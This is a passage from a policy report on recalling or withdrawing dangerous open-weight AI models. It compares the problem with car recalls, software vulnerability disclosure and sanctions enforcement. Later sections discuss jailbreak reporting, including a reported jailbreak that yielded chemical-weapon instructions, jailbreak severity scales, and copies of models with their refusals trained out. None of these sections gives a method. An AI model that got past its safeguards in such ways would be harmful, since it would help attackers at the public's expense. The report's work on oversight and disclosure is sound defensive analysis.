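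That probably overstates how many people chose the old model. The researchers count at most one download per user per model per day, and they leave out models more than a year old to exclude automatic downloads by outdated software. A re-upload counts as a new model, so it passes this filter even if the same outdated software is fetching it from the new address. The comparison also lacks a figure for Runway's page just before the removal, so downloads may have fallen sharply that September or hardly at all. The ranking does show that the replacement became a major source within a year.

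Old models can also stay in use longer than the argument assumes. Lambert and Brand found that American open-weight models remain relatively popular long after their release. For some kinds of misuse, an older model may even be better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already old when Stanford's researchers called it the most popular version for explicit images. Its light filtering is a likely reason, since people who want such images don't need a newer model that refuses to make them.

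Removing a model quickly reduces the number of people who have it but does little to prevent mirrors, because one re-upload is enough to create a mirror. If one downloader in 1,000 re-uploaded a withdrawn model (an invented rate that may well be too low for a popular release), the chance of at least one mirror after 5,000 downloads would be 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%. To keep the chance below half, the developer would have to remove the model before its 693rd download. WizardLM-2 attracted several re-uploaders in a few hours.

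But the developers in these cases did not try very hard. Runway never mentioned a danger. Microsoft left a smaller VibeVoice online, and there is no record on AEmotion Studio's page of a request from Microsoft to take the larger one down. Meta went furthest, but its notice to GitHub covered only one family of repositories. A developer that kept requesting the removal of every new mirror, with the big hubs' help, could probably make a model harder to find than any of these. It might need to contact very few people at first. A single account runs the replacement page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and M-vdBerg has already agreed to comply.

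## What do product recalls show?

A carmaker that discovers a deadly fault is in much the same position as Microsoft or Runway with downloaded weights, because the dangerous product already belongs to other people. The carmaker has some advantages, since it knows how many cars it built, state governments keep records of the owners, and owners pay nothing for repairs. Even so, more than a quarter of the vehicles in the average US recall are still unrepaired over a year later.

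### How a vehicle recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a recall starts when the manufacturer or the agency decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a federal safety standard. The manufacturer then files a defect report that lists the affected vehicles, describes the danger and sets out a plan for a free remedy, usually a repair.

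Next, the manufacturer has to find the owners. Every car has its own identification number, and most manufacturers buy state registration records through data companies, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). Within 60 days of the defect report, the manufacturer must write to each owner by first-class mail. If the remedy isn't ready, the manufacturer sends an interim letter and a second one later. The owner then takes the car to a dealer, who fixes it for free.

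Nobody can force owners to get a recalled vehicle repaired. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to send them more letters, but it has no legal power over those who ignore them. The manufacturer reports its repairs every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* says that recalls do not expire, so late repairs still count.

NHTSA calculates the completion rate as

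vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach)

Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars, of which 10,000 have been exported or scrapped, and repairs 63,000. The completion rate excludes those 10,000, so it is 63,000 ÷ 90,000, or 70%. Manufacturers supply all these numbers, and NHTSA says it cannot verify them.

### The Takata airbag recall

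Takata, a Japanese company, made airbag inflators for much of the car industry. Their propellant can break down after long exposure to humidity and large swings in temperature (Carrier Management, 2024). The inflator may then explode in a minor crash and spray metal fragments into the car. In *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, the independent monitor of the recalls put the number of defective inflators in the United States at about 67 million, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers (Buretta, 2020).

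NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning for All Vehicles*, a February 2026 alert, lists 28 confirmed deaths and at least 400 reported injuries in the United States. The count can lag by years. NHTSA confirmed the 28th death in September 2024, but the crash happened in Alabama in 2018 (Claims Journal, 2024).

Repairs began very slowly. The table's 2014 and 2018 figures come from two Insurance Journal articles, *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014) and *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018). The 2016 and 2017 figures come from *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs* and from Tom Krisher of the Associated Press. The last two come from Axios (2020) and NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021).

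| Date | Inflators under recall | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Not stated (about 8 million cars) | About 6% of cars |
| December 2016 | About 46 million | 27% |
| November 2017 | About 46 million | 43% |
| December 2018 | 50 million | 67% |
| January 2020 | About 52 million, not counting any out of reach | 69% |
| January 2021 | About 67 million | 75%, including inflators otherwise accounted for |

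The share of vehicles repaired kept rising even as the recall grew. The 2021 total includes about 6 million General Motors vehicles that had just been added to the recall and had not yet been repaired.

Sources disagree about how many recalled cars are still unrepaired. Michigan Public (2026), citing NHTSA, reports that about 98% of vehicles have been repaired. Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026), published the same week, reports that CARFAX, a vehicle-history company, counted more than 5 million cars with defective Takata airbags. Car Dealership Guy gives a slightly lower CARFAX figure, 4.8 million, and says that the recall covered more than 40 million vehicles. If 2% of 40 million were unrepaired, that would be 800,000, a sixth of CARFAX's 4.8 million. The way the repair rate is calculated may explain part of the gap. NHTSA says that manufacturers classed up to 30% of Takata vehicles as unreachable,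 and CARFAX may count some of these as still on the road.

### What raised the repair rate

When Buretta's work began in late 2015, most of the manufacturers occasionally sent owners letters in technical English, using registration addresses they rarely updated. He says that recalls of older cars run this way typically stall when about 60% of the cars have been repaired. Among older unrepaired cars, 20% to 30% of ownership records change within a year. Once a recall has passed 60%, about half of the remaining cars have incorrect registration details. NHTSA reported in 2018 that when two manufacturers found a new address for a car, the reason was a change of owner 73% of the time.

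By 2020 the manufacturers were contacting owners at least once a month, by letter, email, phone and social media, and most wrote in Spanish as well as English. They also looked for current addresses in the records of repair shops, insurers and utility companies. Some assigned each unrepaired car to a staff member, who rang the owner, booked the repair and called again if the owner missed the appointment. Many offered a loan car or sent a mechanic to the owner's home.

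Replacement parts were scarce, so NHTSA sorted the vehicles into 12 groups by risk, based on age and exposure to heat and humidity. The riskiest vehicles got parts first.

Ford and Honda told owners of some of the most dangerous cars to stop driving them, according to The Financial Express' *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates*. The repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% by October, and the rate for high-risk Hondas from 2001 to 2003 reached 96%. But warnings do not reach or persuade everyone. NHTSA confirmed a death in a 2006 Ranger that was already under a "do not drive" warning. Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) reports that Honda tried more than 300 times to contact the owner of a 2002 Accord, but the car was still unrepaired when it was in a fatal crash in Kentucky.

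In February 2026, FCA, which makes Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles, extended its warning to all 225,000 of its cars that still needed the repair. FCA US (2026) told dealers to tow each car in or repair it at the customer's home.

Buretta found that after 18 months, completion rates for the Takata recalls were 120% to 200% higher than for other recalls of cars of similar age. He was judging a programme he had helped to shape. He credits its measures in combination, so the comparison cannot show how much any one of them achieved. In NHTSA's 2025 report, nearly every major manufacturer had a lower completion rate for its Takata recalls than for its others. Mercedes-Benz, for example, had repaired 12.2% of its Takata vehicles and 70.2% of its others five quarters into their recalls. These figures don't contradict Buretta's, because they compare old cars with scarce parts against much newer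 ones.

### Why cheap goods rarely come back

For vehicle recalls that began in 2024, NHTSA (2026) gives an average completion rate of 73.4%, up from 66.7% for 2014. Weighted by recall size, the average is lower, at 65.8% for 2012 to 2022. Recalls of child seats, tyres and other equipment have lower completion rates than vehicle recalls. NHTSA says this is mainly because most people register their cars with the state, so manufacturers can find the owners.

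The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles recalls of household goods. Its *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed cases. That is close to the rate for cars, but it includes stock that manufacturers, distributors and shops still held, which is much easier to retrieve than goods in people's homes. Kids In Danger (2024), an advocacy group that obtained CPSC's files, found that companies successfully recalled only 22% of the children's products that consumers already had. In a study of 32 recalls, CPSC found that about 25% of the people it believed were using the product contacted the company.

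Price matters as well as registration. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) record an official's opening remark that many consumers don't claim a free remedy for an inexpensive product and may throw it away. A discarded product is harmless but does not count as corrected, so the official rates probably understate the success of recalls of cheap goods.

Effort and delay also affect how many recalled cars get repaired. About 87% of owners of cars up to three years old get the repair, and these owners often visit the dealer anyway for servicing under warranty. About 80% of vehicles got the remedy when it was available within 60 days, compared with about 50% when it took more than a year. Some of that difference may come from the kind of recall, since the Takata case involved both scarce parts and old cars.

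### How models differ from cars

Copies of an AI model are harder to trace than cars. A car keeps its identification number when someone repaints it or changes its engine, but a model file's hash changes when someone fine-tunes or compresses the model. Buyers usually register their cars with the state, while people who copy a model need not tell anyone. A form at the download page would record the people who download the model there, but not anyone they pass it on to. Unlike someone who sells a car, a downloader who passes the file on still has the model.

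Takata made a component that 19 companies built into their vehicles, which is a fairly close parallel to a base model inside other people's products. But NHTSA could deal with 19 manufacturers, whereas tens of thousands of people may have published versions of a popular base model, many of them without customer records or staff.

The number of recalled inflators in use also falls over time, as dealers replace them and cars are scrapped. But the number of copies of a recalled model can rise, because operators who deleted it can download it again from a mirror and people who never had it can start running it. Without a fixed total, nobody can calculate a completion rate.

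Car owners who ignore an airbag recall mostly risk their own lives and their passengers' lives, so they bear a large share of the harm (s in the earlier model). An operator whose copy of an AI model helps a criminal mostly endangers strangers. Some car owners never get the recall letter, but others ignore a free repair that could save them, so operators, who have less at stake, will probably comply less. Each airbag repair also protects the people in that car even if no other car is repaired, while a single remaining copy of some AI models could do all the harm.

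If 5,000 operators complied with a withdrawal at the average rate for vehicle recalls, 73.4%, 1,330 would keep running the model. At the 98% reported for the Takata airbag recalls, 100 would keep running it.

Models are easier to recall than cars in two respects. Deleting a file takes seconds and needs no appointment or spare parts. And a hosting company that withdraws a model does so for all of its customers at once, whereas recalled cars have to be repaired one by one.

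### What a replacement model would offer

A recalled car comes back as the same car without the fault, so most owners have no reason to prefer the faulty version. The developer of a withdrawn AI model could offer a version with the dangerous ability trained out, or a different model of similar quality.

Suppose the earlier operator, which earned $10,000 from a model able to do $1 billion of harm, can get a replacement that earns it $8,000 and costs $1,000 to install and test. Stopping then costs the operator $3,000 instead of $10,000, so it is worthwhile if the operator bears at least about one part in 333,000 of the harm, instead of one in 100,000. This still assumes that all the others stop. Offering a business a good replacement could therefore do more to persuade it to stop than appealing to its conscience.

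How much a repaired version helps depends on how well it fits what operators already run. A company that has built its own adapters would need the repaired version to have the same structure, and would still have to retest the adapters. A larger replacement may not fit on the same GPUs. Honest users may also like the repaired version less. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5, so its customers had to accept its stricter new classifier. If it had been an open-weight model, many of them would have kept the old copy.

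Offering a replacement does nothing to persuade people who want the fault that led to the recall. Nobody wants an airbag that sprays metal, but some people probably chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 for its light filtering, and they are the users it is most important to reach. No study has measured whether offering a replacement makes operators of withdrawn models more likely to comply. The case for offering one therefore rests on recalls of other products, and it is strongest for operators who run the model for ordinary reasons.

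### Products that update themselves

Recalls come closest to fixing every product when owners don't have to do anything. In 2024 Tesla recalled 1,849,638 cars because their software might not detect an unlatched hood, and it sent the fix over the internet. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2025) shows that Tesla had fixed 90% of the cars by its first report, in October 2024. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) puts the figure at 99.3% by July 2026.

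Two Tesla recalls for physical faults went more slowly. In a recall for a pedal that could get trapped, Tesla had repaired 50% of the 3,878 vehicles by its first report and 92% after five quarters (NHTSA (2025)). In a recall for airbags that might tear, it had repaired 66% of 487 vehicles after four quarters (NHTSA (2026)). Teslarati, a site that follows the company, reports an even faster software recall from spring 2026. Tesla found the fault on 10 April and began sending out the correction the next day, and more than 99.92% of the affected cars had it before NHTSA posted the recall notice on 6 May.

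Many people use AI models through products that the maker can change remotely, as Tesla can with its cars. A phone app that sends its requests to a model on the maker's servers can switch to another model overnight, and its users may not notice. This can work better than Tesla's updates because the app's maker has to change only its own servers, while 13,006 of the Teslas were still waiting for the update after nearly two years. If the weights are inside the product, for example in a car's voice assistant, the maker has to update every device, and any that stay offline keep the old model.

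A remote update works only if the product accepts instructions from its maker. Someone who runs an open-weight model with a program like Ollama has chosen both the program and the model file, and can refuse updates to either.

### What a recall scheme for models would need

A recall scheme would start with a register of operators. Registering every laptop that runs the model would be impractical, and it would remove the privacy that leads many people to run their own copies. A register of hosting companies, and of businesses that rent many GPUs to run the model, would be much smaller and would still cover most large-scale use. It would need frequent updates. Even with compulsory vehicle registration, manufacturers have wrong addresses for many of the cars they most want to find.

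The developer would need a duty to contact these operators, and the hosts a duty to pass the message on to their customers. One letter would not be enough, and 60 days is far too long for a model that could help someone design a pathogen. The first notices should go to the operators that can cut off the most users, just as NHTSA gave scarce parts to the riskiest cars first. The notice also has to explain the danger plainly, which Runway's did not. Unlike an airbag recall, a public notice about a model could set off a rush for copies, as Civitai's did. It would be safer to tell the large hosts privately and give them a few hours to act before announcing the withdrawal.

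A free replacement should be ready on the day the model is withdrawn, because repair rates fall sharply when owners have to wait. Carmakers can pay for repairs with the money they made selling the cars. A developer that gave its weights away may have earned nothing from them, so it might need a fund to pay for the repaired version and for help installing it. Large commercial hosts would be obvious contributors because they earn money from the model.

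Finally, the scheme would have to publish completion rates, as NHTSA does for each recall. Those rates depend on companies reporting their progress, and GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that only 61% of companies carrying out CPSC recalls had filed more than three quarters of their monthly progress reports. Investigators could check hosts' reports by testing their endpoints, although the test results are sometimes wrong. Published rates would also reassure operators that will stop only if the others do. The rate should cover only registered operators, since nobody can count the rest. The scheme should not name operators that are still running the model, because that would give criminals a list of places to find it.

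## What does coordinated vulnerability disclosure show?

Software companies also have to warn honest users of a danger without teaching criminals how to exploit it. Their usual method is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately, and the companies whose products contain it prepare fixes. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date, when the fixes and the details come out together. This period of secrecy is called an embargo.

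Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the closest established practice to what a joint withdrawal would need, because rival companies act on the same day against a shared danger. Researchers have also measured how quickly thousands of independent operators respond when a vulnerability is announced.

### How an embargo works

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability disclosures since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), written by its staff, describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with information about a flaw and whom else to tell. The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "no one". A coordinator is most useful when a flaw affects many suppliers, since the finder may not know all of them. After disclosure, the people who run the software still have to install the fix. *The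 CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* treats this as a separate process called vulnerability management.

CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every extra party and every extra day. Suppose each of n parties has a chance p of leaking the secret on any given day. The chance that the secret lasts d days is (1 − p)^(n × d). With ten suppliers, a 90-day embargo and an invented leak rate of 0.1% per supplier per day, the chance is 0.999^900, or 41%. Halving the embargo raises it to 64%.

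Some parties also stop replying. CERT/CC suggests assuming that they are busy and trying again. That is sensible during an embargo of several months, but the coordinator of a model's withdrawal might have only a few hours. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, advises suppliers in its guidance on multi-party disclosure to be ready to respond quickly if news of a vulnerability gets out early.

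### Spectre and Meltdown

News of Spectre and Meltdown did get out early. These flaws in how modern processors guess which work a program will need next could let an attacker read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. Google researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about them in June 2017. Chipmakers, operating system developers and cloud companies had to prepare fixes, and they agreed to stay silent until 9 January 2018.

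The companies kept the flaws secret for seven months, but the news came out six days earlier than planned. Linux programmers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing in a large change that would slow computers down, with little explanation. On 2 January the technology news site The Register worked out much of the reason, and the companies published the next day. Several smaller cloud companies and operating system projects learned of the flaws at the same time as the public, so they had no fixes ready.

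A model's withdrawal would be at least as hard to hide. If a large cloud company dropped a popular model without explanation, customers would notice as soon as their requests failed. Telling only the largest hosts first, as the last section suggested, could therefore keep the withdrawal secret for hours but probably not days. It would also leave the smaller hosts as unprepared as the small cloud companies were in 2018, and some would keep running the model because nobody had told them.

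Some of the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown slowed computers, and Intel told customers to stop installing one of its early updates because it made machines restart unexpectedly. CERT/CC at first advised people to replace the processor, then dropped that advice. Operators asked to accept a repaired model quickly might reasonably worry about similar problems.

### How long patching takes

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory. Two teams found it independently. After OpenSSL's developers heard about the second team, they published the fix earlier than planned, on 7 April 2014, and most website operators had no advance warning.

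Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for servers vulnerable to the Heartbleed flaw (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). They estimated that it had affected between 24% and 55% of popular sites that use encryption. Two days after the flaw was disclosed, 11% were still vulnerable, and nearly two months later about 3% were. In January 2017, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found almost 200,000 services that were still vulnerable.

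The researchers also tested whether a direct warning helped. About three weeks after the announcement, they looked up the contacts for some 150,000 vulnerable machines and divided the contacts at random into two groups. They emailed one group at once and the other about ten days later. By the time the second group got its emails, 39.5% of the first group's machines had the fix, against 26.8% of the second's, so the emails raised patching by nearly half. But more than 60% of the first group's machines were still vulnerable, although the fix was free and in their owners' interest.

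Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free record-keeping tool for Java programs that companies had built into their products. It let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately in November 2021, and instructions for exploiting it were public by 9 December. Many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j. The first fix was also incomplete, so they had to update more than once.

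Tenable, a company that scans its customers' systems for flaws, found Log4Shell on about 10% of the systems it checked in December 2021 and on 2.5% by October 2022. In late 2023 another security company, Veracode, found that 2.8% of the applications it examined still used a vulnerable version of Log4j.

| Flaw | Time since it became public | What the researchers checked | Still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
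| Heartbleed | 2 days | Popular sites that use encryption | 11% |
| Heartbleed | Nearly 2 months | The same sites | About 3% |
| Heartbleed | 2 years and 9 months | Services that Shodan could find | Almost 200,000 |
| Log4Shell | Less than a month | Tenable's customers' systems | About 10% |
| Log4Shell | Nearly 10 months | Tenable's customers' systems | 2.5% |
| Log4Shell | About 2 years | Applications that Veracode examined | 2.8% |

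The figures for each flaw come from different populations, so they do not form a single curve. They suggest that the early response is quick but a few per cent of systems remain unpatched for years. For a model with 5,000 operators, 3% would be 150 operators still running it.

Tenable also found that on 29% of the vulnerable systems, Log4Shell had come back after a complete fix. This can happen when someone installs an old program or rebuilds a server from an old template. A withdrawn model could return in the same way, without anyone deciding to defy the withdrawal. The earlier calculation of restarts assumed a monthly chance of one in 10,000 per operator, which now looks too low.

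More encouragingly, more than half of the servers vulnerable to Heartbleed were in just ten networks, which were not simply the ten with the most servers. If a coordinator scanned for a withdrawn model and found similar clusters, they would know which companies to contact first.

### Deadlines for patching

The US government sets deadlines for its civilian agencies to fix or contain software flaws. On 17 December 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave them until 23 December to deal with Log4Shell by installing the update, applying another approved protection or taking the affected software off their networks. A month earlier, CISA had begun publishing a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using, usually with two weeks to fix new ones, though it can set shorter deadlines. *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*, a briefing by the security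 company Pixee, reports that a flaw in Adobe's ColdFusion entered the catalogue on 7 July 2026 with a deadline of 10 July, and that attacks had begun within minutes of a security firm publishing its analysis of the flaw.

CISA's catalogue entries commonly require agencies to stop using a product if no protection is available, so the order covers cases where no patch exists. CISA can enforce this because it knows which agencies it is addressing and can require them to report back. Its orders do not bind private companies, although many use the catalogue to decide what to fix first.

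The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts a duty on manufacturers instead. Since 11 September 2026, a company that sells software or connected devices in the EU has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell users, but the reporting rules do not require users to install the fix. It is uncertain how far the Act covers weights that a developer gives away, since it largely exempts non-commercial free software.

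### What changes when there is no patch

Operators who patch Heartbleed keep the same website and protect their own passwords, so they give up little and avoid much of the harm. A dangerous ability in a model may have no patch, and then the coordinator has to ask operators to stop using something that works well for them and mostly endangers other people. The few per cent who never patched Heartbleed are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of how many operators would keep running a withdrawn model.

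In 2004 CERT/CC caused controversy by advising people to use a different browser because of a flaw in the most popular one. Its staff now ask how people would react if it told them to use a different phone, car or bank. Switching models might be as disruptive as changing banks for a company that has built its products on one model.

Publicity also works differently for a software flaw than for a model withdrawal. Publishing a flaw helps attackers for a while, but it also tells defenders what to repair, and attackers have fewer machines to target as more people install the fix. A criminal's own copy of a model stays just as useful however many other operators withdraw theirs.

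The notice may also set off a rush for copies, as Civitai's did. Suppose one recipient in 1,000, the invented rate used earlier for re-uploads, would misuse the model or pass the warning to someone who would. The chance of at least one such recipient is 2% among 20 cloud companies and again 99.3% among 5,000 operators. Shortening the embargo would not help much, because a download takes minutes or hours. Advance notice to every operator is therefore hard to justify while people can still download the model. The developer would do better to get the download sites to remove the files before warning anyone beyond the main hosts, although existing mirrors would remain.

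These drawbacks of secrecy and publicity both shrink if many people already know of the danger. Maintainers of free software are arguing about a similar point now that AI models can find flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a May 2026 message to a security mailing list, Bachmeyer recommended refusing embargoes for flaws found this way, because a criminal may have used the same tool and kept quiet about the result. Another participant had objected that publishing such reports only increases the attackers' advantage. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, takes the more conservative view in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) that coordinated disclosure still works and that AI mainly speeds up attacks, reports and fixes.

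Bachmeyer's argument applies well to a dangerous ability that anyone could find by asking the model a few questions, because months of silence would protect nobody. If a team of specialists needed weeks to draw the ability out, a short embargo gives the main hosts time to act before others find it. Either way, an urgent notice has to stand out from other notices. Participants in a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which assigns standard numbers to publicly known software flaws, said that rising numbers of reports were adding work at every stage, from checking reports to installing fixes.

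An embargo also makes it harder to convince operators. They can test a patch themselves, but they might have to stop running a model before they are allowed to see the evidence against it. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could help by checking the evidence privately and telling operators it had done so. This would matter most to hosts that suspect the developer or a government of other motives.

### Reporting a flaw that several models share

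It is often unclear whom to warn about a flaw in AI. CERT/CC once published a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step. Attackers can make such a classifier give wrong answers by slightly altering its input. The researchers who invented gradient descent could do nothing about products already in use, and nobody had a list of the companies whose products relied on it.

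Researchers at a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI called for standard reports and better ways to share them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Shayne Longpre and colleagues developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws, protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and support a system for passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect.

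*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Eight of them coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report. It found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn a dozen organisations has to fill in their forms one by one, which takes a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

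Their tool, FLARE-AI, produces one report in a standard format that the finder can send to many recipients. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities, since even holding the evidence may be a crime. Other reports require only six answers, though a detailed one can have up to 30. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts can pass a report to the suppliers and issue a public notice.

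FLARE-AI was a demonstration when it launched in July 2026, and it delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues also leave for later the problem of handling flaws that spread through fine-tuning or through services built on another company's model. A coordinator withdrawing an open-weight model would need a solution to this problem, because a warning about the original has to reach the people running its fine-tuned versions.

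Developers' own reporting channels have other gaps. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements to join their programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The terms do not make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

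The two have an interest in better treatment of outside testers, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But they also credit Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies. They propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, warn all affected developers and governments at once, and allow publication after a limited embargo. As they describe it, the warnings would go to developers and governments, so hosts that run other companies' models would still hear only if someone passed the warning on.

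### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Operators also need to know how serious a warning is before they decide whether to stop running a model. Software security has a common scoring system for this, but AI had none when a disputed jailbreak report led to the Fable 5 order. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced a joint scale meant to fill that gap.

Anthropic then published an early draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To rate a jailbreak, the assessor scores it on four criteria and adds up the scores. If the first score is zero, the assessor stops there and gives the jailbreak the lowest rating.

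| Criterion | Low score | High score | Likely position if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can get the same help from existing tools | The model greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Falls as the model itself becomes an existing tool |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | Wide, if someone has trained the refusals out |
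| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try | Easy, once someone shares an altered copy |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | High, if the altered copy is on a download site |

The last column is an inference from the criteria, which Anthropic wrote for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People who hold the weights can often remove the safeguards instead.

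Anthropic uses Log4Shell to explain capability gain. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. The same behaviour would be rated zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and finding it is worth less to an attacker.

The technique in the Amazon report would probably score zero too, because Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale might have made the June dispute between Anthropic and the government more precise. But Anthropic, whose model was in dispute, led the drafting of the scale, and its own tests supported its case on the criterion that matters most. Assessors can raise a rating above the calculated one, for example when nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they cannot lower it.

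Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to decide how quickly one developer should repair its filter, but a poor guide to withdrawing a model that many operators run. Two equally dangerous models would each score zero while the other was available, which is the same problem with substitutes as in the Fable 5 case. A scale for joint withdrawal would have to compare the present with a world in which operators had stopped running every model of that kind.

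The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, in *Explained*), has since released a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, this framework also has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and capability gain limits how much the others can add. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Both frameworks cover hacking, so neither would rate a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

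Some companies that host open-weight models are involved in this work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all offer other developers' open models on their clouds, are helping with Anthropic's draft. Hugging Face helped to build FLARE-AI, and one of the project's four lead researchers works there. The FLARE-AI team consulted 32 organisations, but none of the smaller companies whose main business is running open models for customers, such as DeepInfra, which kept WizardLM-2 online after Microsoft withdrew it. Anthropic has invited other model providers to join its effort, but a small host that has not joined would probably learn of a critical rating from the news, at the same time as people who want a copy of the model.

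## What does sanctions enforcement show?

A small host that learns from the news that a model is dangerous may still keep selling it. Governments often use economic sanctions to solve the same problem when they want thousands of banks, shipping companies and shops to stop dealing with one target. A sanction forbids firms to do business with a named person, company or object, and the government punishes firms that continue. The government doesn't need the target's cooperation to do this.

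### How a list makes firms refuse

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of sanctioned people, companies, ships and cryptocurrency addresses. American firms must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party, and must not deal with that party. The same rules apply to any company at least half owned by listed parties, so a target cannot avoid the sanctions by setting up a subsidiary under a new name.

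Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a firm even if the firm did not know its customer was on the list. Under the main sanctions law, the maximum fine in 2025 was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Banks and other large firms therefore run software that compares their customers with the list.

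Banks do much of the enforcement because they handle the payments for most sales. A furniture exporter that has never heard of the list can lose a sale when its bank stops the buyer's transfer. OFAC can therefore influence many small firms by watching far fewer banks. Cloud companies could have a similar role in withdrawing a model, as in the earlier example of 5,000 operators that rent from 20 clouds.

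### Foreign banks and trade with Russia

Primary American sanctions mainly bind Americans, so foreigners can take over the business that Americans give up. Koning (2024), who blogs about money, says they merely displace trade. Secondary sanctions deal with this by threatening foreigners who keep trading with the target. The threat works because the United States can cut them off from its market and banks.

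In an executive order on 22 December 2023, President Biden threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The order covers banks that do so "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). Debevoise's *Executive order creates new secondary sanctions* (2024) explains that the order gives foreign banks no compliance duties. They risk becoming targets themselves, and a bank that loses its accounts at American banks can no longer easily make payments in dollars.

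Turkish banks halted payments involving Russia that same month and tightened their checks, according to reports cited in Global Trade Review's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks*. In the first quarter of 2024, Turkey's exports to Russia fell by a third, to $2.1 billion, and its exports to Russia and neighbouring countries of civilian goods with military uses fell by 40%, to $93 million. Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, which relays these figures from the Financial Times, says that extra exports to Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Georgia did not make up the difference. Traders could still get round the banks, but doing so was becoming more expensive and less convenient.

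The figures have no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. The order is still the most likely main cause given the timing, especially as banks elsewhere reacted too. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of recent US secondary sanctions authority targeting foreign financial institutions* cites reports that banks in China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia were delaying or refusing Russia-related payments.

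Banks also refused more than the order required, which lawyers call over-compliance. The order was aimed at Russia's military industry, but Turkey's total exports to Russia fell by about $1 billion, far more than its whole trade in goods with military uses. Yet about 60% of that trade continued.

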